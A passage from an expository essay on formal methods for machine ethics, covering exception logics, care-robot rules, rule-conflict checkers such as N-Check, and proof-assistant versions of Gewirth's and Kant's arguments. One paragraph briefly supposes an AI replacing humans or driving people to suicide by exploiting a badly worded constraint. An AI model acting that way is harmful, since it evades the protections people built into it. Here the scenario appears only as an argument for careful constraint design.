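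One suggestion is to apply the fallback duty only once its condition is settled. At half past five the residents are still inside, but there is time to move them, so the adviser should press for evacuation. After six it should give its advice about the lifts instead. It is hard to decide what counts as settled. Carmo and Jones proposed a logic in which people's decisions can fix the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people could then escape a duty by deciding not to fulfil it. A coordinator who announced at five that nobody would drive would from then on get advice only about the lifts. The adviser could avoid this by displaying the main duty beside the fallback for as long as the main duty can be fulfilled.

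### Exceptions that cancel a duty

A duty still holds when someone breaks it, which is why people apologise, but an exception removes the duty. Someone who misses a lunch arranged with a friend to rush a choking child to hospital has done nothing wrong. An adviser should treat broken duties and exceptions differently, but rules written with ordinary implication cannot cancel a duty. If an author writes "everyone ought to get vaccinated" and "people with a medical reason not to are not obliged to", adding one person with such a reason produces a contradiction.

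Default logic avoids this, much as answer set programs do, with rules of the form "if p holds, and nothing known rules out q, conclude r". Defeasible logic does something similar by letting rules compete. *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning* (Dennis and Perea del Olmo, 2021) presents a program with three kinds of rule and a ranking among them. A strict rule has no exceptions ("whales are mammals"). A defeasible rule usually holds ("mammals generally live on dry land"). A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. With "whales do not live on dry land" as a defeater, the program stops concluding that a whale lives on land, but it does not conclude that the whale lives anywhere else.

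The researchers first tried the program on Covid-19 guidance. Ms L. was unvaccinated and had no exemption. The program concluded that she ought to get vaccinated, wear a mask, and stay away from work and the pub. Ms C. was also unvaccinated, but she was a key worker with a medical reason to avoid the vaccine. The program concluded that she ought only to wear a mask and stay away from the pub. People who write such rules can add exceptions without changing the existing rules, which is useful when guidance changes every few weeks.

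The second trial concerned Mrs A., an 88-year-old with anaemia, possibly from a bleeding stomach, who refused treatment. Because anaemia can impair judgement, the program recommended, whether or not she had refused, that the doctor obtain consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin. Dennis and Perea del Olmo acknowledge that this advice has no order. It does not put consent before the examination or make the examination depend on consent.

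When they added a living will, the program recommended nothing. They had written the rule about refusal as a defeater, so it could block the duty to treat but could not establish a duty not to treat. A doctor who saw an empty screen might not know whether the patient's refusal was decisive or the program lacked data. The rule about living wills also doesn't depend on what the document contains. It treats any patient who has one as being in her right mind, so a living will about some other treatment would give her refusal the same force.

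The logics also differ when two duties conflict and nobody has ranked them, as when a person promises one friend that they will meet Jones and promises another that they won't. Standard deontic logic gives a contradiction. Dennis and Perea del Olmo's program would derive neither duty. A default logic would typically give two sets of conclusions, one for each promise, and leave the choice open.

### Translating "unless"

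A rule for care robots shows how easily an exception can be mistranslated into formal logic. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them. If the user is undressed, it should keep them closed and tell the user why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026) write in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* that earlier work on such "when, then, unless" rules followed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in treating "unless" as an inclusive "or". "Open the curtains unless the user is undressed" then means that the curtains open or the user is undressed. The formula is true whenever the user is undressed, so a robot that opened the curtains anyway would satisfy it.

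A second exception makes the problem worse. Suppose the robot should open the curtains unless the user is undressed or asleep. Written as one rule, this is p ∨ q ∨ r, and either exception releases the robot from the obligation. If an author writes a separate rule for each exception, the result is (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), which requires the robot to open the curtains unless the user is both undressed and asleep.

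Assadi and Inverardi replace "unless" with a chain of conditions: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them; else open them. This chain gives the right action in every case, but it omits the explanation to the user. It also does not match their general pattern, which turns "when c₀ then a₀, unless c₁ in which case a₁" into "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁". In the original rule c₀ is the user's request, but in the chain it is "the user is dressed". A robot that applied the pattern to the original rule would open the curtains at every request and never check the exceptions.

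| User who asks for open curtains | Original rule | General pattern | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Open | Open | Open |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | Keep closed and explain | Open | Keep closed |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open | Open | Open |

A safer translation checks for a request first and then tests the exceptions from last to first.

### Terms that hold by degree

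"Undressed" and "highly distressed" have no sharp boundary. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. The user rates how dressed each garment makes her, for example 1 for a dress, 0.8 for sleepwear, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 0.4 for a top and 0.1 for a hat or socks. She also sets a threshold for counting as dressed, here 0.8. Only the highest value in each category counts, because extra pairs of socks do not make anyone more dressed. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, which is above the threshold.

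The paper's formula adds one value per category, but its step-by-step algorithm adds only distinct values, so the two can give different results. If a user rated tops and trousers at 0.4 each, the formula would give 0.8 and classify her as dressed, while the algorithm would count 0.4 once and classify her as undressed.

The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each rule assigns a low, medium or high level of distress, worth 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the robot averages these values, weighting each rule by how well the measurements fit it. In the worked case the average is 0.635, which is above the cut-off of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains on an undressed person. Assadi and Inverardi chose 0.6 because they say high distress dominates above that point. But if only medium and high rules apply, equal weights give 0.65, and a score of 0.635 means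 that medium has 55% of the weight and high has 45%.

Unlike a yes-or-no predicate, degrees let users say what "dressed" means to them. The robot still has to open the curtains or leave them closed, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. The measurements are also proxies. For a 40-year-old, any heart rate from 90 to 153 counts as medium, and a frightened person sitting still could easily fall within that range.

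### Settling clashes between rules

Authors can settle clashes with weights, as in the ethics calculator, but then keeping enough lunch dates would eventually outweigh helping a choking child. Lexical priority uses no numbers and settles every clash between rules of different ranks in advance. Authors can also rank particular pairs of rules, as Dennis and Perea del Olmo do. Health can then take priority over privacy in one kind of case without taking priority everywhere, but this method covers only the clashes someone has foreseen. Particularists doubt that any fixed ranking of principles is right in every case.

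Asimov's three laws rank human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival last, so preventing even a minor injury takes priority over any order. A robot saving a library from fire on its owner's orders would have to leave the books to stop a visitor from stubbing a toe. The ranking also gives no guidance when both options break the same law. If a robot can stop an attacker only by injuring him, acting and standing by both violate the First Law.

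Asimov did not always rank his laws strictly. In his 1942 story *Runaround*, a robot on Mercury is casually ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Because the robot was expensive, its makers had strengthened its Third Law (self-preservation). The laws work like weights, so the robot gets stuck circling the pool at the distance where the Third Law balances the Second (obedience).

Risk is a harder problem for lexical priority. Suppose the flood ruleset puts F4 before F3, so that a trip is permissible on the narrow reading, and the trip has a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing a pedestrian. If any risk of killing breaches F1, the adviser must recommend staying, however many residents would drown. If only certain killing breaches F1, the vehicle could drive through a crowd at a 99% risk of killing someone.

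In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes a way between these extremes. The system calculates the expected breach of duty for each option, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some unit, and uses expected value to break ties. With a unit of 0.01 deaths, the drive's 0.0001 rounds to zero and F2 can recommend a trip. The same risk to each of a billion people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, which does not round to zero. A rule that ignored small probabilities would ignore both risks.

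Someone still has to choose the unit, and people could evade it by splitting a large risk into small ones. A thousand acts that each carry a 0.001 risk of death would all round to zero, although the expected number of deaths is one. Barrington suggests making the unit finer as risk accumulates, so an adviser would need a record of earlier trips.

Rounding small risks to zero can also make what someone ought to do depend oddly on what they know. In one of Barrington's cases, Ronnie aims a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at Amber. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing would kill her and not firing would let many others die. If it is not, firing would only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. If he knows whether the loaded chamber is in position, he ought not to fire in either case. If he does not know, and a 1% risk rounds to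 zero, he ought to fire, because of the lives he might save. Barrington accepts that absolutists violate a standard principle of decision theory here, but denies that this makes them irrational or less able to pursue their goals.

Barrington's main argument for absolute constraints is that they protect against errors elsewhere in the system. Suppose people think there is a one in a million chance that killing millions could ever be the right recommendation, and a one in a thousand chance that an error in the welfare metric would produce it. If the program recommends it, an error is about a thousand times more likely than a correct answer. The argument is convincing for mass killing but much weaker for a rule like F3, since risking a vehicle is often right.

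A constraint could also stop a system from replacing humans with a larger number of happier beings, even if the system had correctly calculated that this would raise total welfare. Barrington prefers a constraint to training the system to believe that humans are worth more than any number of such beings, because a false belief would spread to the system's other conclusions. How well the constraint protects people depends on its wording. A system that is forbidden to kill, but still has reasons to bring about people's deaths, might make their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

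## What automatic checks find: conflicts, gaps and excess

Exceptions, time limits and rankings make it hard to foresee how rules will work together. Two rules that are usually compatible may conflict in a particular situation. A computer can search for such conflicts with a satisfiability check, which looks for a situation in which all the formulas in a set are true. If one exists, the program returns it as an example; otherwise, it can return a proof that there is none.

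*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) applies these checks to SLEEC rules, the "when, then, unless" rules introduced earlier. The method is called N-Check, and the software is called LEGOS-SLEEC.

### Five faults

N-Check represents a possible course of events as a trace, an ordered list of moments. Each moment has a time, the events that happen then, and the value of every measure, such as whether the user is dressed. A ruleset allows a trace if the trace breaks none of its rules. Adding a rule can therefore shrink the set of allowed traces but never enlarge it.

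Four of the faults come down to whether some set of traces is empty:

| Fault | Meaning | Traces the program looks for | Fault if the set is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | A rule can never apply without a breach of some rule | Those that obey every rule and in which this rule applies | Empty |
| Redundancy | The other rules already require what this rule requires | Those that obey all the other rules and break this one | Empty |
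| Over-restriction | The rules exclude something the system is meant to do | Those that obey every rule and contain the wanted behaviour | Empty |
| Insufficiency | The rules fail to exclude a behaviour that someone has named as unacceptable | Those that obey every rule and contain the unacceptable behaviour | Not empty |

The checks for over-restriction and insufficiency use the same search, which tests whether the rules allow a given behaviour. The rules are too restrictive if they block a wanted behaviour and insufficient if they allow an unacceptable one. A person has to decide whether the behaviour is wanted or unacceptable, because the program cannot determine this.

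The fifth fault is situational conflict, where people can usually obey all the rules together but cannot in some possible situation. To detect one, the program must find a series of events that breaks no rule but after which every possible future breaks one. This is harder than checking whether a set is empty, so N-Check uses a shortcut. It looks for a moment when one rule requires an event within a certain period and other rules forbid that event throughout the period. Any conflict it finds is real, but it misses conflicts in which no required event is blocked outright.

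### A robot that must both stay and leave

One of the paper's examples has two rules about a fall:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 10 minutes
when SupportCalled then LeaveUser within 15 minutes
```

Suppose someone wants the robot to stay with a fallen user for at least 30 minutes. The call must happen by minute 10, so the robot must leave by minute 25. No trace that obeys both rules keeps the robot there for 30 minutes, so the rules are over-restrictive.

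The authors might respond by allowing 25 minutes in the second rule. A robot that calls at minute 10 can then stay until minute 35, so the over-restriction disappears. But the check asked only whether a long stay was possible. The robot could still call at once and leave a minute later. If the authors name leaving within 30 minutes of a fall as unacceptable, the program will find that trace and report an insufficiency. They could then add a third rule:

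```
when UserFallen then not LeaveUser within 30 minutes
```

With the original limit of 15 minutes, this rule would have produced a vacuous conflict, because no robot could respond to a fall without breaking a rule. With the limit of 25 minutes, a robot can obey all three rules by calling at minute 10 and leaving at minute 32. But if it calls at minute 2, it must leave by minute 27 and also stay until after minute 30. This is a situational conflict, and the robot can avoid it only by waiting more than five minutes before it calls for help.

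Raising the limit to 35 minutes lets the robot call immediately, but one conflict remains. If the robot called support for some other reason 20 minutes before the fall and has not left yet, it must both leave within the next 15 minutes and stay for the next 30. An author working by hand could easily have stopped after the first repair and missed this conflict.

### Nine systems and 233 rules

To test the method, eight of the paper's co-authors (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers) wrote 233 rules for nine systems. The systems included a robot that helps people dress, a forest-protection system that treats tree diseases, a triage system for emergency departments and software that monitors a driver's attention. The rule writers first reviewed the rules by hand. Co-authors who had developed N-Check then ran the checks, which took less than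 a minute per system, and the rule writers judged whether each reported fault was real.

They confirmed 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 over-restrictions and 38 insufficiencies. The program found no vacuous conflicts. These counts add up to 68 issues, but the abstract gives a total of 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later version of the software, reports 40 issues for 233 rules. The counts by type are a better guide than the totals.

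Feng and colleagues think the manual review explains the absence of vacuous conflicts. This is plausible, since a rule that can never apply without a breach is relatively easy to notice. The situational conflicts remained after the same review. Each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures. The team concludes that the rules conflict only in very limited circumstances, but this does not follow from the number of measures, because a conflict that depends on two common conditions could occur every day.

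Every system had at least one insufficiency. The rule writers dismissed six more as spurious because the concerns behind them were too general. Some cases took long discussion. For example, the program showed that the rules let patients disconnect the sensors that monitored their health, but people had to judge whether this was morally bad.

The rule writers then made 87 changes to the rules. They added 52 rules (60%), refined 20 (23%), deleted 9 (10%) and merged 6 (7%). Most of the changes were additions, as one would expect when most of the faults were gaps, but 20 of the new rules were for a single system, which teaches self-driving cars to give way to emergency vehicles. A new rule can conflict with the old ones, so a team needs to repeat the checks after each repair. The writers also had to define 15 new events or measures because the rules had no way to refer to something that mattered,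 and they set one case aside as too complex.

Co-authors built the case studies and also judged how helpful the diagnoses were, a weakness the team acknowledges. The team kept the rule writers separate from the developers throughout, but had no control group. The study is good evidence that the checks find faults careful readers miss, but much weaker evidence about how well outsiders would use them.

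### Concerns that nobody states

All 38 insufficiencies began with a concern that somebody had written down, and the program cannot find an insufficiency without one. For example, a ruleset whose only rule tells the robot to leave within a minute of a fall has no conflicts or redundancies, and it passes all five checks until somebody writes down that the robot should stay. Calinescu and colleagues list determining when a ruleset is sufficient as an open problem, and they call for formal criteria for when to stop adding to it.

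A concern has to describe a bad outcome, but its author need not foresee the cause. The modellers of the smart home in the first section had not realised that their doctrine would forbid the lights. If their rules had been in a form that such a checker accepts, the concern "there is a fire and nobody evacuates" would have exposed the failure. The flood rules are consistent, but on the narrow reading of harm they recommend staying. An author who had named "the river rises and nobody leaves" as unacceptable would have learned of the problem without knowing that F3 caused it. The method is little help, though, with outcomes that no author recognises as bad.

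Someone also has to express the concern correctly. The N-Check paper gives "exists OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed" as one example of a privacy concern, but this formula describes a dressed person asking for open curtains, which is no threat to privacy. A few pages later, the paper gives the same formula as an example of desirable behaviour. The checker handles it correctly both times, reporting first that the rules fail to prevent the behaviour and then that they allow it.

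Conflicts can hide gaps. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give an example with two rules, "when A then B" and "when A then not B within 10 minutes". No allowed trace contains A, so the checker cannot find an unacceptable behaviour that involves A, and the rules appear sufficient. The flood ruleset has the same problem on the wide reading of harm. It forbids every option when both wings are occupied, so it would pass any test for unacceptable behaviour in that flood. A third rule, "when A then C", would also appear redundant, but only because the first two already exclude A. The team therefore recommends resolving vacuous conflicts first, then situational conflicts, then insufficiency and over-restriction, and redundancy last.

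The checker in the same paper also misses conflicts that depend on what events mean, because it treats their names as arbitrary symbols. If one rule requires a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications and another requires it to send the user a warning, the checker finds no conflict. The team used the language model GPT-4 to suggest which events and measures were related, and it correctly identified these two as contradictory. Because language models also make mistakes, a second program removes logically inconsistent suggestions, and people review the rest. A false relation that is consistent with the others can get past the program, so the reviewers need to know the system well.

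### Explaining and resolving conflicts

A checker's output can be hard for a lawyer or ethicist to use. A model checker that analyses SLEEC rules reports a conflict as a string of event names separated by "tock", its unit of time. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that passes this output to a language model, together with the rules and a plain description of the system. The language model then describes a scenario in which the rules clash and suggests two ways to resolve the conflict.

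The researchers tried the tool with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, but do not say how many people took part. They had planted four faults in each of two rulesets, one for a home-care robot and one for a forest-monitoring drone. Each group worked on one ruleset with the language model, then on the other without it, and had 25 minutes for each. With the model, one group fixed all four faults in the robot's rules in 12.5 minutes, and the other fixed all four in the drone's rules in 25. Without it, each group had fixed two when time ran out.

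The assisted task always came first, so practice does not explain the difference, though tiredness might. Each ruleset had only one group per condition, so differences between the groups could also have contributed. The study measured whether the conflicts were gone but did not assess the quality of the new rules. A group could remove a conflict quickly by deleting one of the two rules.

Kolyakov and colleagues cut irrelevant information from the diagnoses. The earlier software displayed the value of every measure at each moment, while the new version displays only those that appear in the conflicting rules. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each worked faster with the new version, although they had worked on different cases with the old one, and the new editor also completed code for them. For a gap, the software lists existing rules that mention the same events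 as the concern. The list helped when it had three rules, but less when it had nine. Gaps were the most common fault in the nine systems, and they remain the hardest to repair with the software's help.

The home robot's rule about emergency calls shows how much a resolution can depend on the definition of conflict. If a user fell and didn't want the robot to call for help, the rule originally banned it from calling for four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues shortened the ban to one minute because it could block a call about a fire. Under the old rule, if the fire alarm sounded a minute after the fall, the robot had to call by minute 3 but was forbidden to call until after minute 4. The one-minute ban ends early enough for the robot to meet that deadline.

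But the alarm might sound before the fall. The robot then has two minutes to call. Suppose it still hasn't called a minute and a half later, when the user falls and refuses help. The ban now lasts until two and a half minutes after the alarm, so the robot cannot obey both rules. A robot that always calls as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this. Calinescu and colleagues found the original conflict with a method that looks for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together. The revised rules are compatible by that standard, but they still conflict by N-Check's definition because the robot reached the situation without breaking a rule.

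Some conflicts reflect a disagreement about values, which changing a time limit cannot settle. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) record the goal and the value behind each rule so that people can trace a conflict back to them. In their example, a network of body sensors monitors a patient's health, and she reduces her consent from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking her outdoors. One rule then forbids the tracking and another requires it. The first comes from a goal about respecting consent and the second from the system's purpose of monitoring vital signs.

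Two specialists in software requirements and the engineer responsible for the system negotiated a solution. The engineer objected that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking. That resolves the conflict, but the patient's decision no longer stops the tracking, and no patient took part in the negotiation. The checker would also have reported the conflict as resolved if they had deleted the duty to monitor instead.

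The formal definition of the consent goal also contains a problem that a check for conflicts would not find. In words, the goal is to monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised. In symbols, it is:

∀s ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) → ¬Monitor(s)

As printed, the formula applies only when consent is full. Under partial consent, when the restriction matters most, it forbids nothing.

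### Enforcing the rules at run time

A robot's design can break the rules even when the rules themselves have no faults. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design for the home robot in which the engineers mistakenly let it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The model checker produced a trace in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot calls for help only after the four-minute limit.

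Another approach is to enforce the rules while the robot is running. The software in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* monitors the robot's surroundings, works out which obligations apply and sends the robot tasks that override its existing plans. The researchers tested it on nine rules for a robot in a rehabilitation centre, using 750 random combinations of conditions. They used a small wheeled robot in place of the care robot, with simulated sensor readings. The software produced the expected obligations in every case, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds.

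The expected obligations came from the rules themselves, so this is not evidence that the rules are right. The paper assumes that the ruleset is complete and defines the robot's state as ethically respectful when no rule calls for action. It acknowledges that an incomplete ruleset can leave the robot in an unacceptable state with no rule to correct it.

One of the nine rules appears to have such a gap. At mealtimes, the robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. There are three exceptions, in this order:

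- If the patient is asleep, the robot gently wakes her.
- If she is in REM sleep, it lets her sleep and informs the nurse.
- If she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts the nurse.

The software checks each exception only if all the earlier ones hold, so the last one, which alerts the nurse about the risk, applies only if the patient is also in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat. Most readers would expect the last exception to apply whether or not the patient is asleep, as it would under Calinescu and colleagues' convention, in which the outermost exception takes precedence.

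The researchers may intend other software to handle this danger, as they say they do for severe physical problems during exercise. If they don't, the rules have a gap that none of the 750 tests could have exposed, because the expected answers followed the same interpretation of "unless". An insufficiency check could have exposed it if someone had first recorded the concern that a patient might be awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia without anyone alerting the nurse.

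## Missing premises found by machine-checked proofs

Authors usually have arguments for their rules, and software can check those arguments too. In a proof assistant, an author writes the premises and the conclusion as formulas and supplies the steps between them. The program accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. Isabelle, a widely used proof assistant, can also run automatic provers, which fill in small steps, and the model finder Nitpick, which checks satisfiability.

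### Too few premises and contradictory premises

Suppose the authors of the flood ruleset want to prove that the coordinator ought to send the vehicle to the west wing, or OB Send(west). Their only premise is that the residents there need it to survive:

1. Needs(west)

The proof fails, and the model finder returns a counterexample, a situation in which the residents need the vehicle and nobody has a duty to send it. That might be an outrage, but nothing in the premise excludes it. The authors must either give up the conclusion or add a premise they had taken for granted, such as:

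2. ∀x (Needs(x) → OB Send(x))

The conclusion now follows. But the residents of the east wing need the vehicle too, so the new premise also creates a duty to send it there. Adding the fact that the vehicle cannot go to both wings makes the premises contradictory in standard deontic logic, so any statement can be proved from them. The proof assistant would accept a proof that the vehicle ought to go west and another that it ought to stay where it is, without warning, because every step in both proofs is correct.

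A model finder can show that the premises are consistent by finding a situation in which they are all true. If it finds none, the premises may still be consistent, because the program may have searched only small situations.

A checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises in the chosen logic. It does not show whether the premises are true or whether the formulas express what their author meant. If Needs(x) stood for "x would enjoy a drive", the proof assistant would accept the same proof.

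### Gewirth's argument for rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from an agent's interest in succeeding and ends with rights to freedom and well-being for all agents. By freedom he meant control over one's own behaviour through unforced and informed choice. Well-being ranges from life and health to education and income. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* points out that the argument proves only that every rational agent must hold that all agents have these rights, not that they actually have them.

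Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated the argument into Isabelle. They worked from these main steps, numbered as in a book by the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld:

- (1) I act for some purpose, so I am a purposive agent.
- (2) My purpose is good, in my view.
- (3) I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
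- (4) My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, at least for me.
- (5) I have a right to my freedom and well-being.
- (13) Every purposive agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Because the steps are in the first person, the researchers used a logic in which a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone says it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, although the speaker could have been somewhere else.

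The steps alone did not yield a valid proof. *Theory GewirthArgument*, the commented source file, identifies premises that the researchers had to add or sharpen:

| Premise | Origin |
|---|---|
| Whatever purpose I act for is good, in my view | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good for me, so is whatever I need for it | Gewirth |
| Every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
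| Being a purposive agent is an essential property of anyone who has it | Added |
| Each agent's freedom and well-being are possible but not guaranteed | Added |
| If something is possible, it ought to be the case, given that an agent necessarily regards it as good | Added |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible | Sharpened from "ought implies can" |
| Someone interferes with something exactly when it is not possible | Added |

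The researchers also defined rights, so that I have a right to something if it ought to be that nobody interferes with my having it. In the proof, I necessarily regard my freedom and well-being as good, so I ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have them, so it ought to be that nobody interferes with my having them. By the definition, I have a right to them. An ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second.

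The researchers ran the model finder Nitpick repeatedly as they added premises. At the start, when they tested only the underlying logic, Nitpick found a model but a second model finder, Nunchaku, did not. *Theory GewirthArgument* calls this surprising, and it shows why a failed search does not prove a contradiction. For the finished theory, Nitpick found a model with one individual and two possible worlds, so the premises are consistent. But a model with one individual contains no clashes between people, so it does not show how the premises work in a flood where saving one wing means abandoning the other.

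### The step from need to right

Critics reject the step from (4) to (5). Gewirth defended it by supposing the opposite, as Pomona College's class handout *Gewirth's Argument* (2019) explains. If it is false that others ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone, then they may take them away, and so I may be without them. That seems to contradict the claim that I must have them, but "must" here refers to what I need in order to act, and "may" to what others are permitted to do. Other notes from Pomona College raise the question of whether needing a heart transplant to live logically commits someone to believing they have a right to one, and most people would probably say it doesn't.

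To get from (4) to (5), the formal proof replaces Gewirth's defence with the added premise that something ought to be the case if an agent necessarily regards it as good. In the source file, the researchers call this the weakest premise they had found that would allow the step, and they describe the problems they fixed in Gewirth's argument as minor. That may be fair for the other additions, but anyone who denies that needs create duties will deny this premise as well. The proof leaves that dispute unsettled but reduces it to a single premise that both sides can examine.

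The premise about interference is also stronger than it looks. If a flood makes it impossible for a resident to survive, the premise implies that some individual is interfering with her survival. It also makes "nobody interferes with my well-being" equivalent to "my well-being is possible". The formal right therefore amounts to "it ought to be possible for me to have freedom and well-being", which does not mention other people, although Gewirth meant a duty that they owe.

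The generalisation from (5) to (13) has drawn even more criticism. According to *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024), which defends Gewirth, much of the critical attention has focused on the step from prudential claims, which protect the agent's own interests, to moral ones. Gewirth held that this step was purely logical. The Isabelle proof partly supports him, because it starts with an arbitrary agent and then generalises by an ordinary rule of logic. The first version, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller published as *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), established only that each agent must claim a right for itself. In April 2019 they added a stronger version, in which each agent must also accept the rights of all the others.

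But the formalisation uses the same symbol for both what I ought to pursue for my own purposes and what others owe me. It cannot distinguish prudential claims from moral ones, so it cannot show that the move between them is legitimate.

Philosophers still disagree about the argument. In *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights and Moral Duties*, a philosophy professor recalls accepting Alasdair MacIntyre's objections to Gewirth. After reading an article in 2018, the professor concluded that MacIntyre had attacked a position Gewirth did not hold.

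### Kant's test in a proof assistant

Immanuel Kant's universal law test checks whether everyone could act on a maxim, the principle behind an action, without contradiction. In his best-known example, someone who needs money falsely promises to repay a loan. If everyone did this, nobody would lend, so the promise would no longer get anyone a loan.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) adds Kant's universalizability test to a deontic logic in Isabelle. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, and the test prohibits any maxim whose goal would fail if everyone adopted the maxim. Isabelle's Nitpick tool found a counterexample showing that the test does not follow from the logic alone. Nitpick also found a model of the logic with the test included, so the two are consistent.

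Singh's formal version of Kant's test for maxims was consistent only because it excluded some of them. When applied to every maxim, the test produced a contradiction. The contradiction came from maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh reports that the philosophical literature had not discussed these maxims. A careful reader of Kant might have dismissed them as silly without noticing that the test cannot cover them.

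A proof assistant can also list the facts that a proof uses, which reveals any premises it does not need. Singh examined a case in which a murderer comes to the door and asks where his victim is. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that you may lie to him, because he must suppose that you don't know what he is planning and so would believe the lie even if everyone in your position told it. Singh entered several assumptions from this argument, and Isabelle proved that the lie was permissible. But according to a comment in the proof, the assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition and the proof does not use them, so the result agrees with Korsgaard's conclusion without depending on her reasons.

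Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a formal version is faithful to Kant. One is that obligations never contradict each other. Singh's version passes all eight, and an earlier one by Moshe Kroy passes two. This is limited evidence that Singh's version is more faithful, since Singh checked it against the same tests while developing it.

### Replacing listed intuitions with facts

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) turns to Kant because of two objections to rulesets built from listed moral intuitions, such as "do not harm" and "help others". One is that these rules evaluate actions and ignore the agent's purposes, so they cannot distinguish a company that cuts pollution out of duty from one that does it for publicity. The other is that they assume people can list their intuitions in advance. A rule against harm would forbid a surgeon to cut into a willing patient until someone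 thought to add an exception.

The objection about purposes matters less for decision support, because a coordinator who wants to look heroic should send the vehicle to the same wing as one who acts from duty. The surgeon's patient also consents, unlike a stabbing victim, and a rule about actions can take consent into account. The objection about listing is harder to answer, given the gaps that N-Check found in rules written by experts.

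Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, also want to do without moral intuitions. They treat an action as the result of a plan, "if these reasons apply, do this". For an agent a with reasons C and action A, the plan passes only if:

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

P stands for "it is physically possible that" and ◇ for "the agent can rationally believe that". In words, I must be able to believe that I could still act for my reasons if everyone with those reasons did the same. Their example is a customer who plans to steal a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If every such customer stole, the shop would lock up its watches and install a security system, so he could no longer get away with it.

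An agent could try to pass the test by describing the plan very narrowly. For example, an ambulance driver might plan to use the siren to avoid being late for a meeting with the boss. Few drivers are ever in that position, so sirens would still work if they all did it. Hooker and Kim therefore require a plan to be as general as the agent's real reasons. If the driver would also use the siren to pick up the children from day care, the real reason is that being on time is important, and the plan fails. To apply this requirement, someone has to know what the driver would do in other cases.

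In Olson's version, a maxim consists of an action and a purpose. It has no separate part for circumstances, partly to prevent such tailoring. The maxim's universal law is that everyone with that purpose performs that kind of action. A maxim is permissible if an agent can will both it and its universal law without contradiction. Olson does the proofs by hand.

In Olson's example, Karli wants money to travel and considers making a false promise to repay her friend Jan. Olson supplies three facts about the world:

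- B1: Someone else also wants travel money.
- B2: A promise to repay brings travel money only if the person who receives it believes it.
- B3: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

Under the universal law, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. By B1, someone wants travel money, so someone makes a false promise. By B3, nobody then believes promises to repay, and by B2, such promises no longer bring travel money. Karli therefore wills a world in which her promise does not work. But in acting on her maxim, she also wills that her promise works, so the maxim is impermissible.

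The proof relies mostly on the three facts. The contradiction depends on B3, and without it the test would permit the false promise. But B3 also makes the test too strict, because people go on believing promises even though some are false. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

Olson does not mention that, under B3, a single false promise once made by a stranger makes the test forbid honest promises too. If the facts include that false promise, nobody believes any promise to repay, and no promise can bring travel money. In Olson's logic, an agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it given the facts. Someone who plans to borrow money and really repay it therefore wills both that the promise works and that it does not, which the test forbids.

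Singh's proof that lying is wrong relies on the weaker premise that if everyone tells the same falsehood, nobody believes it. This premise does not apply when only one person lies. It also does not cover borrowers who each falsely promise to repay their own loans, because they tell different falsehoods. A proof about them would need a different premise.

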